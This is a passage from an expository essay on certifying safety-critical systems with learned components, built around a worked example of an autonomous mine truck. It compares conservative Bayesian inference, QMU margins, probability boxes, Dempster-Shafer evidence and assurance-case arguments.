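| 50% | 71.1% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 21.5% | 5,710 |

If the engineers are 50% confident, the truck needs more demands than the 2,995 of the statistical rule, even though the assessor has added a favourable opinion. The odds that the truck is good start at even and must reach 19 to 1. If a good truck could never fail, this would take 2,943 demands, almost the same as the statistical rule. But the worst good truck sometimes fails, so each demand without a failure is about 10% weaker as evidence that the truck is good, and the number rises to 3,270. The worst case also puts the other half of the prior entirely on trucks that only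 just miss the target, which are the hardest to catch. The engineers' opinion reduces the testing only if they are more than about 56% confident.

No amount of clean testing can support a claim stricter than ε. If the company wanted to claim 1 failure in 20,000, the worst prior would put all the good trucks at 1 in 10,000, and the confidence in that claim would be zero.

A single failure lowers confidence more than it does under the statistical rule. The engineers' statement leaves open the possibility that the good trucks are perfect, and a perfect truck cannot fail, so one failure in 1,000 demands reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero. The assessor can recover some confidence by arguing that no truck is perfect. If mechanical faults alone cause at least 1 failure in 100,000 demands, the truck needs about 5,400 demands with one failure to reach 95% confidence, compared with 4,742 under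 the statistical rule.

### Driverless cars, and how caution can go wrong

Zhao, Salako and colleagues at Heriot-Watt University and City, University of London, applied the method to RAND's problem of showing that driverless cars kill no more often than human drivers. They assumed a finished car whose chance of a fatality is the same on every mile and independent of the other miles. In their example, the company aimed to build a car a hundred times safer than human drivers. With 90% prior confidence that the car met this goal, 69 million miles without a death would be enough to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as a human driver, compared with 275 million under RAND's method. With only 10% prior confidence, the requirement rose to 476 million.

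The comparison also changes after one death. The assessor with 90% prior confidence would then need 3.9 billion miles to support a somewhat stricter limit, more than three times the 1.15 billion needed with a uniform prior.

The 69 million figure depends on the 90% belief that a new car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, which is hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest that evidence for this belief could come from a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means, and from how often similar systems with similar verification turned out to be free of dangerous faults. They accept that researchers still have to work out how to support beliefs this strong. Their less extreme example, a vehicle for restricted industrial or farm use, uses the same three numbers as the truck and needs fewer than 1,000 clean miles.

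They also found that an assessor who tries to be cautious can end up too optimistic by choosing the wrong prior, because the worst prior depends on the claim. If the claim is about confidence that p is below the target, the worst prior puts the bad trucks just above the target. If it is about the average failure probability and there are few tests, the worst prior puts them further above, because a truck that fails often raises the average even if it is unlikely to have passed the tests.

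Suppose the mine truck has completed only 100 demands. The prior that gives the highest average failure probability assumes that bad trucks fail about once in 96 demands. If an assessor used this severe-looking prior to check the 0.001 target, the confidence would come out at 96.2% and the truck would pass. The correct worst case gives 90.8%. The first figure is higher because that prior makes bad trucks fail so often that 100 tests are enough to rule most of them out.

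### Carrying evidence over to a new version

Retraining normally invalidates the truck's test record. Zhao and colleagues offer a partial remedy for a new version, or for a move to a new city, if the assessor can state a confidence that the new failure rate is no worse than the old one. If a car has already covered its 69 million miles and the assessor is certain that the failure rate is no worse, it needs no more test miles. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million new miles, and at 80% about 170 million, which is more than the first version needed.

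The same formula gives similar results for the truck. If the assessor is 99% sure that retraining did not make it worse, the truck needs about 110 new clean demands. At 95%, it needs 847, slightly more than the 830 for an untested truck whose engineers are 90% confident in it. At that point, using the old tests requires no less new testing than relying on a direct belief in the new version, because the old record cannot reduce the doubt about the change itself. In the worst case, the old truck was perfect and the new one just misses its target, and more success with the old truck only strengthens the case that the old one was perfect.

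*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies related reasoning to a vehicle that moves to easier surroundings, where adverse scenarios make up 9% of its work instead of 14%. With 200 clean runs in the new place and no earlier evidence, confidence in a 0.001 limit was 84.4%. Adding a thousand clean runs from the old place raised it to only about 89.9%, where it levelled off.

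### When clean tests stop being good news

All these calculations assume that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let the assessor doubt that assumption. They use a model by Jerome Klotz with two unknowns, the overall probability of failure and the probability of failure given that the previous test failed. If the second is higher than the first, failures and successes both come in clusters.

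In the extreme case, all tests have the same outcome. A truck that just misses its target then has a 99.9% chance of passing the first test, and if it does, it passes all the others, so a million clean demands would be no stronger evidence than one. Real tests are unlikely to behave like this, but an assessor may reasonably suspect something close to it, because the testers may have staged only easy demands or the scorers may have overlooked the same kind of failure every time.

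If the assessor allows a 1% chance that the truck's tests are positively correlated in some way, the confidence after 1,000 clean demands falls from 95.7% to just under 95%, and the truck needs a few more demands to pass. With a 5% chance, the confidence after 1,000 clean demands is 92.3%. It peaks at 92.9% after about 2,200 and then falls, to 87% after 10,000, so testing alone can never bring it to 95%.

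A very long run without failures can eventually reduce confidence in a truck. Even a good truck fails once in 10,000 demands, so faulty tests become a better explanation for the run than a good truck. Salako and Zhao found that confidence does not eventually fall in this way if the assessor can give some probability to the system having no faults at all, because a faultless system would also never fail. An assessor might argue this for a simple nuclear shutdown system, but it is hard to argue for a learned braking system. A few failures can help instead, because a mix of failures and successes shows that the tests are not perfectly correlated. The assessor then needs many more clean demands to make up for the failures.

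They advise settling such doubts before testing begins. For the truck, an independent check of how the company chose and scored its demands could be more useful than testing another thousand demands. The opposite suspicion, that successes and failures tend to alternate, makes almost no difference after a run with no failures.

### Backup claims

A certificate usually rests on one main claim, and people seldom ask what happens if it is wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly wrong such assessments can occasionally be. They calculate the risk on the next demand from both possibilities:

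risk ≤ (confidence in the claim × claimed limit) + (doubt × worst failure probability if the claim is wrong)

Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a system's probability of failure per demand is at most 10⁻⁹, and certain that it is at most 10⁻³ even if the first limit is wrong. The first limit contributes about 10⁻⁹ to the overall bound, and the 1% doubt contributes 0.01 × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁵. The assessor can therefore vouch only for a bound of about 10⁻⁵, which is ten thousand times the claimed limit and comes almost entirely from the 1% doubt.

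For the mine truck, this matters most in fog, where no tests have reduced the doubt. Even if the engineers' 90% confidence in their main claim extends to fog, they have not said how often the truck would fail if that claim is wrong, and it might fail every time. The risk on the first foggy demand would then be 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 1, or about 10%. Suppose the engineers can also defend a backup claim that the truck fails on no more than 1 foggy demand in 100, even if their main claim is wrong. The risk falls to 0.00109, or about 1 in 920. Also improving the main claim a hundredfold, to 1 failure in a million, would reduce the risk only to 0.00100.

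Work on the main claim therefore does little for the people who work beside the truck in its first week. They benefit more from a weaker claim that is very likely to hold, which might come from a low speed limit in fog or a second layer of protection. If the engineers are only 90% sure of this backup claim, the remaining 1% of total doubt brings the risk back up to about 1 in 90. Bishop and colleagues propose a chain of such claims, each weaker than the last and each with its own probability of holding if the previous one fails. They also want companies and regulators to collect data on how often safety claims have been wrong, and by how much, because without it the amount of doubt is also a guess.

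### Letting a system earn a larger role

As a system keeps running without failure, high failure rates become less believable, so the risk an assessor can vouch for falls even without a backup claim. Bishop and colleagues give the example of an assessor who is 80% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. After 1,000 demands without failure, the assessor can vouch for a risk of about 1 in 10,000 per demand, which is still ten times the original limit.

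A regulator can use this by approving a system for a short period at a time. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this would work for aircraft. It notes that a successful type may make 10⁸ or 10⁹ flights in its lifetime, while test flights before certification may number only about a thousand, which is too few to predict a faultless lifetime. But the regulator needs confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger.

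The natural measure here is the chance that the system gets through the next period without a failure. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the lowest value of this chance for any number of stated beliefs and any record of successes and failures. As before, the prior that gives the lowest value concentrates the probability for each belief at a single point, but the points now depend on the length of the period.

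With the engineers' 90% confidence and no tests, the truck could have as much as a 10.9% chance of failing at least once in its next 100 demands. That limit drops to 1.4% after 1,000 demands without failure and 1.2% after 2,000. It cannot fall below 1%, the risk for a truck that fails once in 10,000 demands. After 1,000 demands without failure, the limit for the next 1,000 is 11.9%. The company could therefore start with one truck and 100 closely watched demands, then add trucks as more demands are completed without failure.

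*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version for driverless vehicles called confidence bootstrapping. It ties each stage of deployment to a conservative lower limit on the chance of failure-free operation over a set future period. The approach keeps early exposure small but requires each stage to resemble the last. A summer without failures is poor evidence that a truck will drive safely in its first November fog. If the system is retrained between stages, the earlier results no longer support the next stage unless the assessor can defend a belief that the new version is no worse.

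Robots can repeat the calculation while they work. In *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023) simulated an underwater robot that inspects six mooring chains at a wind farm and cleans them if necessary. Cleaning carries a tiny risk of catastrophic damage, which the robot has never experienced. They call such damage a singular event because it should happen at most once before engineers change the robot or its mission.

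For such events, an expert divides the possible rates into bands and gives each band a probability. In the simulation, the probabilities were about 88% for a damage rate below roughly 10⁻⁸ and about 10% for the next band, up to roughly 10⁻⁷. The method then calculates the lowest and highest average rates consistent with these beliefs and the damage-free time so far. Because it gives a lower limit, the method also works for desirable one-off events, such as finishing a difficult task, where overestimating the rate would be the dangerous mistake.

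Before each cleaning attempt, the robot checked which plans kept the probability of mission failure within 5% and left enough energy to finish, then chose one that cleaned the most chains. At the third chain, all eight plans were acceptable at first. Seven remained after one failed attempt, and five after a second. The third attempt worked. The simulation shows that a robot can do these calculations during a mission. It cannot test whether the expert's 88% was right, because the damage rate in the simulator is itself an assumption.

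### Objections to the cautious calculation

The worst prior puts all its probability on two failure rates, 1 in 10,000 demands and just over 1 in 1,000, though no engineer believes that these are the only possibilities for the truck. Salako and Muhammad explain that such priors "do not represent the assessor's beliefs per se". The constraints express the beliefs, and the two points show only how low confidence in the target could be if those constraints are all that anyone can defend. An assessor who finds the result too harsh can add another belief if there is evidence for it. For example, if the engineers can also justify 95% confidence that the truck fails on at most 1 demand in 2,000, confidence in the target after 1,000 demands without a failure rises from 95.7% to 97.9%. As the assessor adds more such beliefs, the answer approaches that of an ordinary Bayesian calculation.

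That is a good defence of the method as a minimum standard, but a weaker one for using the result as an estimate. Two trucks with the same guaranteed confidence may differ greatly in safety. A company that always plans for the worst case may also delay a machine that would have replaced a more dangerous human driver.

The result's dependence on one number, the prior confidence, is more troubling. At 90% the truck passes, but at 88% it reaches only 94.7% and fails. Few engineers could explain the difference between being 88% and 90% sure. Salako and Zhao recommend repeating the calculation over a range of plausible values, which would at least show the assessor that this truck is a borderline case. Defenders of the method can also say that a conventional Bayesian calculation depends on the same judgement and on many unstated ones. But this does not make the 90% right, and whether engineers'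 stated confidence matches their record is a separate question. An assessor who cannot find evidence for at least 89% should ask for more tests.

The assessor may also count the same evidence twice. The formula needs the engineers' confidence from before the 1,000 demands. If they watched the tests and then said 90%, that figure already reflects the absence of failures. Engineers who began at 79% could have reached 90% by applying the same cautious formula to the tests. An assessor who then updates their 90% on the same 1,000 demands gets 95.7% and approves the truck, although the evidence supports only 90%.

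To avoid counting the same tests twice, the engineers should record their confidence, and their reasons for it, before testing starts. Those reasons can include the design, the development process and the history of similar systems, but not the tests that the assessor will count later. The assessor's file on the truck does not show when the engineers arrived at their 90%. If it was after the staged demands, the assessor cannot count those demands again, and the truck needs 830 new ones.

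## Use margins and ranges instead of a single probability

The cautious Bayesian calculation produces a single figure, and the truck's approval can depend on whether its engineers are 88% or 90% sure. They may have no defensible figure for fog. Some analysts conclude that when knowledge is this poor, giving any single probability overstates what is known. They recommend that the assessor instead report how far the truck is from its limits, how wrong that distance might be, and lower and upper bounds on whatever the evidence doesn't settle.

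### Margins in place of nuclear tests

Two US nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, began developing QMU in 2001 as a shared method for assessing warheads. The United States stopped testing warheads underground in 1992, but its weapons laboratories must still report every year on whether the warheads would work. Los Alamos and Livermore had records of about 1,000 earlier nuclear tests, but only a few of those aimed to collect data on the uncertainties in a particular part of the warhead, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2006), a report by the US Congress's audit office.

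Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005), in *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, reviewed the method for JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. They explain it with a petrol engine. A spark needs a minimum energy to ignite the fuel. Well above that minimum, a slightly weaker spark makes almost no difference to the engine's power, but below it the fuel does not burn. They call a step like ignition a performance gate, and the steep drop around the minimum a cliff. Ordinary error analysis assumes that a small change in an input causes a proportionate change in the result. This assumption fails near a cliff, so QMU measures how far the system is from it.

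Katz (2018) warns in *Quantifying "Cliffs" in Design Space* that designs which minimise cost or weight frequently end up close to cliffs. He built a simple model of igniting gas and found that near the cliff the energy released was sensitive to every quantity in the model, including those a designer cannot control.

*Use of the QMU Methodology*, the central chapter of a 2009 National Research Council review that Congress requested, sets out the basic calculation for a gate. The margin, M, is the best estimate of the system's performance minus the best estimate of the minimum it needs. The uncertainty, U, is how far the performance might fall below its estimate plus how far the minimum might be above its estimate. If M/U is above 1, the system still passes the gate when both estimates are as wrong as the analysts think credible. Eardley and colleagues subtract U from M before dividing by U,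 so their ratios are lower by 1.

### What the reviews endorsed, and what they could not settle

Both reviews backed the method. Eardley and colleagues called it "highly promising", though unfinished. M/U was between 2 and 10 for most of the possible failures the laboratories showed them. One component had an unsatisfactory ratio, so its designers changed it, which slightly reduced margin elsewhere. The National Research Council judged QMU a "sound and valuable framework" that helps the laboratories decide which research to pay for, but held that QMU alone could not certify a warhead and would depend on expert judgement for the foreseeable future. The laboratories' 2007 assessment explicitly applied QMU to only one performance measure for each type of warhead, according to the National Research Council's *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review*.

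Neither review could establish how large M/U has to be. The white paper that introduced the method required the margin to exceed the uncertainty "significantly", but GAO points out that it never defined the word. The laboratories had not agreed whether U meant one standard deviation or two, a choice that changes the ratio by a factor of two.

Combining uncertainties from different sources was even harder. A warhead simulation leaves out some physics, models other parts crudely, runs on computers too slow for full accuracy and uses imperfect input data. The National Research Council thought that even if the laboratories could estimate each of these errors, combining them into a single U would remain a problem that "needs further attention". GAO found that Los Alamos and Livermore were calculating and combining uncertainties differently.

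The laboratories checked that each gate had enough margin, but they did not try to combine the gates to calculate the probability that the whole nuclear package would work. A panel advising the weapons agency had seen no evidence that anyone could calculate it from the margins and uncertainties, even in principle.

### The truck's stopping distance

The ten stopping trials suit QMU because they measure a distance that can be compared with a fixed limit. The mean stopping distance was 38 m and the limit is 50 m, so the margin M is 12 m.

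Part of the uncertainty comes from ordinary variation between stops, which ten trials measure only roughly. If the distances follow a bell curve, 95% of stops fall below the true mean plus 1.645 true standard deviations. The assessor has only estimates from ten trials, so to be 95% confident of covering 95% of stops, they have to add 2.91 estimated standard deviations to the estimated mean. This multiplier, called a tolerance factor, gives an allowance of 2.91 × 3 = 8.7 m, of which 3.8 m is due to having so few trials.

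The rest comes from fog, which wets the road. Nobody has tested the truck in it, but suppose the engineers judge that it could add up to 5 m to a stop. The assessor can combine the two amounts in either of two standard ways:

| Rule | Total uncertainty | M/U | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sum | 8.7 + 5 = 13.7 m | 0.87 | Fails |
| Root sum of squares | √(8.7² + 5²) = 10.1 m | 1.19 | Passes |

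The direct sum allows for a long stop and the full effect of fog occurring together, and it needs no assumption about how the two are related. Eardley and colleagues describe the root sum of squares as customary when errors are independent, and addition as more conservative. The root sum of squares gives a smaller total because independent errors seldom reach their extremes together and often partly cancel.

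I would use the direct sum for the truck because the wet road in fog lengthens every stop. The root sum of squares treats the 5 m fog allowance as an error that is equally likely to shorten or lengthen a stop. If fog adds 5 m, the average foggy stop is 43 m, and the allowance for variation brings the total to 51.7 m, which is over the limit. The two rules give different results for any fog allowance between 3.3 m and 8.2 m, so an assessor should choose the rule before seeing which one the truck passes.

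Even a pass would not show that the truck meets its target of at most 1 failure in 1,000 demands, because the 8.7 m allowance covers only 95% of stops. If a stop longer than 50 m counts as a failure, the assessor should cover 99.9% of stops. With ten trials, that raises the tolerance factor to 5.2 and the allowance to 15.6 m. M/U is then 0.77, so the truck fails even in clear weather. About 32 trials with the same mean and standard deviation would bring the clear-weather allowance within the 12 m margin. The tolerance factors also assume that stopping distances follow a bell curve, and ten trials are far too few to check that assumption for the longest 1 in 1,000 stops.

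### Margins for a learned component

The stopping trials measure the truck's brakes and tyres, but the hardest part to certify is the network that decides when to brake. The official reviews of QMU cover warheads, so they don't show how well it works for a learned component. Acquesta adapts a Sandia scale for machine learning, but the scale grades how well analysts have handled their evidence and does not calculate a margin. Levy and Katz's RoMA comes closer to doing so. In their example, the mean score is 1.7 standard deviations from the failure threshold, which amounts to an M/U of 1.7 for a single image.

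To calculate a margin for the truck's network, an assessor could measure the distance at which it first recognises a person, which must exceed the truck's stopping distance. Suppose the network recognises people at 80 m on average and the truck needs 50 m to stop. The margin is then 30 m, and U, the allowance for uncertainty, has to cover the people whom the network recognises late. The network might never recognise someone crouching beside a wheel. The recognition distance would then be zero, and no allowance based on the spread of the other distances would cover that case.

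A warhead designer can study the physics to locate a cliff. A learned network can change its answer abruptly between similar images, so it may have many cliffs where nobody has looked. QMU can still handle the physical consequences of the network's decisions, such as stopping distance, but I doubt it can give a trustworthy U for the decisions themselves.

### Keeping a range of distributions

Even from a well-chosen M/U, the assessor cannot tell how often the truck will exceed its limit. Calculating that normally requires a probability distribution for everything uncertain, including the effect of fog. The laboratories' analysts had assumed that every value in an input's range was equally likely, and the National Research Council questioned what the shape of the resulting output distribution could mean. It concluded that when analysts know too little to justify a distribution for the inputs,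 they can only put bounds on the output.

For each distance, a probability box gives the lowest and highest probability of stopping within that distance. These bounds form two curves that enclose all the distributions the assessor cannot rule out. If the assessor can separate random variation from lack of knowledge, the slope of the curves reflects the variation and the gap between them reflects the lack of knowledge.

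Suppose that stopping distances in fog follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 m, and that their mean is between 38 m, if fog has no effect, and 43 m. At 38 m, the truck exceeds the 50 m limit about once in 32,000 stops. At 43 m, it does so about once in 100. The target of 1 in 1,000 lies between these rates, so the evidence is not enough to tell whether the truck meets it in fog. An analyst could get a single probability by treating every mean in that range as equally likely, but the result would depend on an untested assumption.

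The true range is wider because ten trials also leave the standard deviation uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.1 m to 5.5 m. Combining the extremes gives a failure rate between about 3 in a billion and 1 in 10.

### Evidence for, evidence against, and neither

Evidence theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, applies the same caution to claims. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains it with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Only one side certainly has a star, so the lower value for the probability of rolling a star, which Lohn calls Belief, is 1/6. Up to four sides could have a star, so the upper value, which he calls Plausibility, is 4/6. Someone who had to give a single probability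 might say 1/3, based on the sides they had seen, but nobody could tell from that answer that half the die was unknown.

The claim is that the mine truck meets its target of 1 failure in 1,000 demands. The engineers are 90% confident that it meets a stricter target, so they give the claim 0.90 support. If they have no evidence against the claim, the remaining 0.10 stays uncommitted.

The test results must first be converted into a degree of support. A truck that just misses the target would have a 0.63 probability of failing at least once in 1,000 demands, so an assessor might count the run without failures as 0.63 support for the claim that the truck meets the target, and leave 0.37 uncommitted. This is a convention, because the theory doesn't require an assessor to treat the probability of catching a bad truck as the strength of the evidence.

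Dempster's rule for combining sources treats each source as either reliable or uninformative. The claim lacks support only if both sources are uninformative. If they are independent, the probability of this is 0.10 × 0.37 = 0.037, so the combined support is about 0.96. The upper value is 1 because neither source gives evidence against the claim.

The lower value of 0.96 is close to the 95.7% from the conservative Bayesian calculation. In that calculation, the remaining 4% is the probability that the truck misses its target, while in evidence theory it is uncommitted, and more information could move it either way. If the engineers meant their missing 10% as evidence that the truck would miss its target, the upper value also falls to 0.96 and the range becomes a single probability. Lohn warns that an analyst cannot tell from one stated figure whether the engineers had evidence against the claim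 or only lacked evidence for it, so someone has to ask them how strong the evidence against it is.

Dempster's rule also requires the sources to be independent. If the engineers formed their opinion after watching the tests, the rule counts the clean run twice. For experts who have assessed the same evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which works roughly like averaging. In his example, two experts assign 0.045 and 0.06 support to a claim, and each leaves 0.70 uncommitted. Pooling gives a support of 0.052, while Dempster's rule gives 0.078, higher than either expert's figure. Pooling the truck's two sources with equal weight reduces the support from 0.96 to about 0.8.

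Sources that contradict each other cause more trouble. Suppose that an independent reviewer finds a weakness in the training data and gives 0.80 support to the opposite claim, that the truck misses its target, leaving 0.20 uncommitted. Most of the combined weight now falls on a contradiction, in which one reliable source shows that the truck meets the target and another shows that it does not. Dempster's rule throws the contradiction out and scales up what is left. Yager's rule, a common alternative, treats it as ignorance:

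| Rule | Support for the target | Upper value |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Yager | 0.19 | 0.97 |

Under Dempster's rule, the truck looks fairly safe and little seems unknown, while under Yager's rule the assessor knows almost nothing. I think Yager's answer is better here because serious disagreement between competent people is a reason to investigate, and Dempster's rule hides that disagreement. Lohn concedes that no rule suits every case and that some combinations produce paradoxical results. Anyone who uses this calculus, including to score the arguments in a safety case, should therefore report which rule they chose and what another rule would have given.

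### CSET's case for changing the question

Lohn writes about the risk that AI causes a catastrophe, for which there are no repeated events to count. He discusses a study in which sceptics put the probability at 0.001 and concerned experts put it at 0.25. He shows that both groups could, in principle, see equally strong evidence for catastrophe, even though their figures differ by a factor of 250.

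Lohn divides each group's view into support for catastrophe, support for no catastrophe, and ignorance. The sceptics might hold 0.0005, 0.4995 and 0.5, and the concerned group 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.998. Dividing the support for catastrophe by the total support on both sides, without counting ignorance, gives 0.001 for the sceptics and 0.25 for the concerned group. In that case, the groups would disagree only about how much evidence there is against a catastrophe. We cannot tell from the published probabilities whether this is what they think. Lohn therefore wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong it is that it will not.

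Lohn argues for Belief and Plausibility mainly because they communicate risk better than a single probability does. Using them does not make the experts better informed. He accepts that they are also attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that people may be worse at estimating them than probabilities, which they have had more practice with.

The two questions are useful for certification too, because they help keep assessors from mistaking a lack of evidence of danger for evidence of safety. The truck's tests support neither the claim that it is safe in fog nor the claim that it is dangerous there. Unless the engineers can justify extending their 90% to fog, the range for fog is 0 to 1. An assessor who looked only for evidence of danger would find none and might approve the truck, while one who required evidence of safety would refuse it.

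### Bounds that assume very little

Mathematicians have tried to give M/U a firmer meaning by calculating the highest failure probability consistent with a short list of facts. Optimal uncertainty quantification, which Houman Owhadi and colleagues described in 2013, considers every distribution and every system model that fits those facts and finds the highest and lowest failure probabilities among them. Conservative Bayesian inference takes a similar approach to priors.

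Suppose the assessor knows only that the truck's stopping distances have a mean of 38 m and a standard deviation of 3 m. In the worst case, the truck stops at 37.25 m 94.1% of the time and at 50 m the other 5.9%. No distribution with that mean and standard deviation reaches 50 m more often. If the assessor can also show that the distances cluster around a single peak, the probability of reaching 50 m is at most 2.6%. If the distances follow a bell curve, it is 0.003%. Most of the truck's apparent safety in clear weather therefore comes from the assumed shape of the distribution.

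McDiarmid's inequality uses different facts. It extends Hoeffding's inequality, which deals with averages, to any quantity that depends on several independent inputs. For each input, the engineers work out the largest change it could cause in the stopping distance while the others stay fixed. They square these changes, add them up and take the square root, which gives a total D. The chance that a stop exceeds the mean by r or more is then at most:

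exp(−2r² ÷ D²)

Suppose that load can change the truck's stopping distance by up to 6 m, road surface by up to 8 m and brake temperature by up to 4 m. D is then √(36 + 64 + 16), or 10.8 m. With a 12 m margin, the probability of exceeding the limit is at most about 8%. To lower that bound to 1 in 1,000, the truck would need a margin of about 20 m.

Wallstrom (2013) noticed in *On the application of McDiarmid's inequality to complex systems* that a much simpler calculation often does better. The three changes add up to 18 m, so if the mean lies halfway between the shortest and longest possible stops, no stop can be more than 9 m above it. The truck then always stops within 47 m, and its 12 m margin is enough. Wallstrom argues that QMU originally worked this way, with U as an absolute limit on the possible error, so that a ratio above 1 would mean a failure probability of zero.

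Wallstrom shows that McDiarmid's bound can be narrower than the absolute bound only if many independent inputs each have a small effect. For a 0.5% chance of exceeding the bound, the effective number of inputs must be above 10.6. He calculates this number by dividing the square of the summed changes by the sum of the squared changes, which gives 2.8 for the truck. In the computer models he had examined, it was often only three or four. He also admits that both kinds of bound will require unattainable margins for many typical systems. The truck's absolute bound also depends on a complete list of inputs. Adding an overlooked one, such as fog or a worn tyre, would increase it.

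Scovel and Steinwart (2018), in *Hypothesis Testing for Validation and Certification*, use McDiarmid's inequality to work out how large the ratio must be, which the QMU reviews left open. They divide the measured margin by D and derive the minimum ratio for a given failure probability, number of tests and risk of wrongly accepting a bad system, which gives the ratio a definite meaning. For 1 failure in 1,000, ten trials and a 5% risk of wrong acceptance, the truck's ratio must be at least 2.25, but it is 1.11. The truck would need a margin of 24 m, twice what it has.

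They also consider a system that will be used in untested conditions. Their method then needs a limit on how far the distribution of results in the new conditions can differ from the tested one. For a target of 1 in 1,000, the probability of the truck stopping within any given distance must differ by less than 0.001 between clear weather and fog. The method makes this assumption explicit, but a certifier cannot justify it without fog tests. By their formula, estimating the difference that precisely with 95% confidence would take nearly nine million stops in fog.

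### When the range is too wide to decide

An assessor has to approve or refuse the truck, and a failure rate between 3 in a billion and 1 in 10 does not seem to help them decide. Critics can fairly object that honest ranges for complex systems are often this wide, so a certifier who insisted on them would refuse almost everything. If the certifier instead picks a value from inside the range, they are making the judgement that the method was supposed to expose, without recording it.

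Defenders reply that the width is useful because it shows what the company should do next. With the direct sum and 95% coverage, the truck fails partly because having only ten trials makes the allowance for variation larger. Thirteen more stops in clear weather, with the same mean and standard deviation, would reduce that allowance to 7 m and bring M/U just above 1. Trials in fog could replace the engineers' 5 m figure with a measurement. A single probability of failure would not have shown the company which of these tests to pay for. The National Research Council valued QMU for much the same reason.

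The reply works well when the company can narrow the range. It is weaker when the uncertainty comes from something nobody can test or bound, such as the people the network might never recognise. The range then stays wide however long the analysts work on it, and the only safe rule is to base the decision on its unfavourable end. The assessor is then back to using a single worst-case figure, although the other end of the range still shows how much of the problem is ignorance.

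Increasing the margin is often easier than reducing the uncertainty. Braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so driving 10% more slowly would shorten the truck's average stop to about 31 m and raise the margin to 19 m. If the variation between stops shrank in the same proportion, the allowance for 99.9% coverage would fall from 15.6 m to 12.6 m, and M/U would be about 1.1 even with the full 5 m for fog added directly. If the variation stayed the same, M/U would be about 0.93 and the truck would still fail. Eardley and colleagues caution that a change made to increase a margin can introduce new uncertainties, so the company should repeat the stopping trials at the lower speed and check that the network still recognises people at least as early as before.

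## Judge a structured argument as a whole

Every calculation so far has relied on something its formula could not supply, such as a fair sample of demands or a complete list of what can lengthen a stop. Supporters of assurance cases conclude that a test result means little until someone explains what the tests covered and why the result should hold in service. They want the certifier to judge that explanation, including the numbers in it.

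Aviation gives some support for judging the argument as a whole. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify a system against its safety requirements. The requirements were at fault, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, where nobody dealt properly with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. Even thorough testing against a wrong requirement does not reveal that the requirement is wrong. Kaas, in *Assuring AI safety*, argues from philosophy that someone can claim to know, and not merely believe, that an AI system is safe if a well-structured argument supports the claim with evidence that others can challenge.

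### An assurance case for the truck

An assurance case is a tree. The claim that the certifier has to accept is at the top, subclaims that together should establish it are below it, and the evidence is at the bottom.

Suppose the mining company asks for approval in clear weather only. Its top claim is that the braking system is safe enough for that work, failing on at most 1 in 1,000 demands. Five subclaims support it:

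| Subclaim | Evidence in the file | What only judgement supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The truck completed 1,000 demands in a row, and nobody saw it fail on any other | Test log | The log leaves nothing out |
| 2. The scorers would have caught any failure | Scoring rules | How late a stop has to be to count as a failure |
| 3. The demands were a fair sample of clear-weather work | Traffic and weather records | The company has thought of every condition that matters |
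| 4. The tested system is the one that will enter service | Version records | Small differences between trucks are harmless |
| 5. The truck will stop work when fog arrives | None | How thick the fog must be, and whether anything will detect it in time |

The statistical bound is the rule that takes the assessor from the first four subclaims to a failure probability, so it does not appear in any of these rows. After 1,000 demands without a failure, it reaches only 1 in 330. The company can run the other 1,995 demands, or it can add a sixth subclaim, that the engineers had good grounds for their 90% before testing began, and use the cautious Bayesian calculation. The right-hand column stays the same either way, since a longer run of the same demands would not show that the company had chosen the right ones.

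### Separating what happened from what it means

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, propose stricter rules for building and checking such arguments. In their main example, which resembles the truck case, an analyst wants to use random tests to support a claim about a system's probability of failure on demand, as some nuclear assessors do.

The analyst first argues in one step from the test report to a failure probability with a stated confidence. When a reviewer objects, the analyst sees that this step mixes the fact that the system passed N tests with the inference that a system with such a record is reliable. The inference needs a statistical model and a separate claim that the model applies here.

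Isolating the fact shows that it is too loose, because almost any system will eventually pass N tests if earlier failures don't count. The analyst therefore rewrites it as N successive demands without a failure, and no other failures observed. The first row of the truck's table follows the same wording.

Next the reviewer asks how anyone knows that the tests were done properly. The answer requires four more claims: the method of judging each outcome is sound, the test procedure is sound, the tested software is the actual software, and nothing else could have spoiled the tests. Analysts usually improvise such a list for each new case. Bloomfield and Rushby would rather have engineers write it once, as an explicit theory of sound testing that specialists can review and other projects can reuse.

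The finished argument has one branch for random variation, which depends on the number of tests, and another for doubts about the testing itself. A more ambitious version combines the two in a Bayesian network, a diagram of conditional probabilities that experts supply. This adds new doubts because the experts' figures may be wrong, and they might give different ones next month. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is rarely credible that anyone could supply all the probabilities.

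### Looking for reasons to doubt

The testing example includes a fourth claim, that nothing else could have gone wrong, because Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive, meaning that if the subclaims are true, the claim above them must be true. They allow weaker steps during development, but suggest marking each one with an unsupported claim that something is missing, so that nobody forgets the gap.

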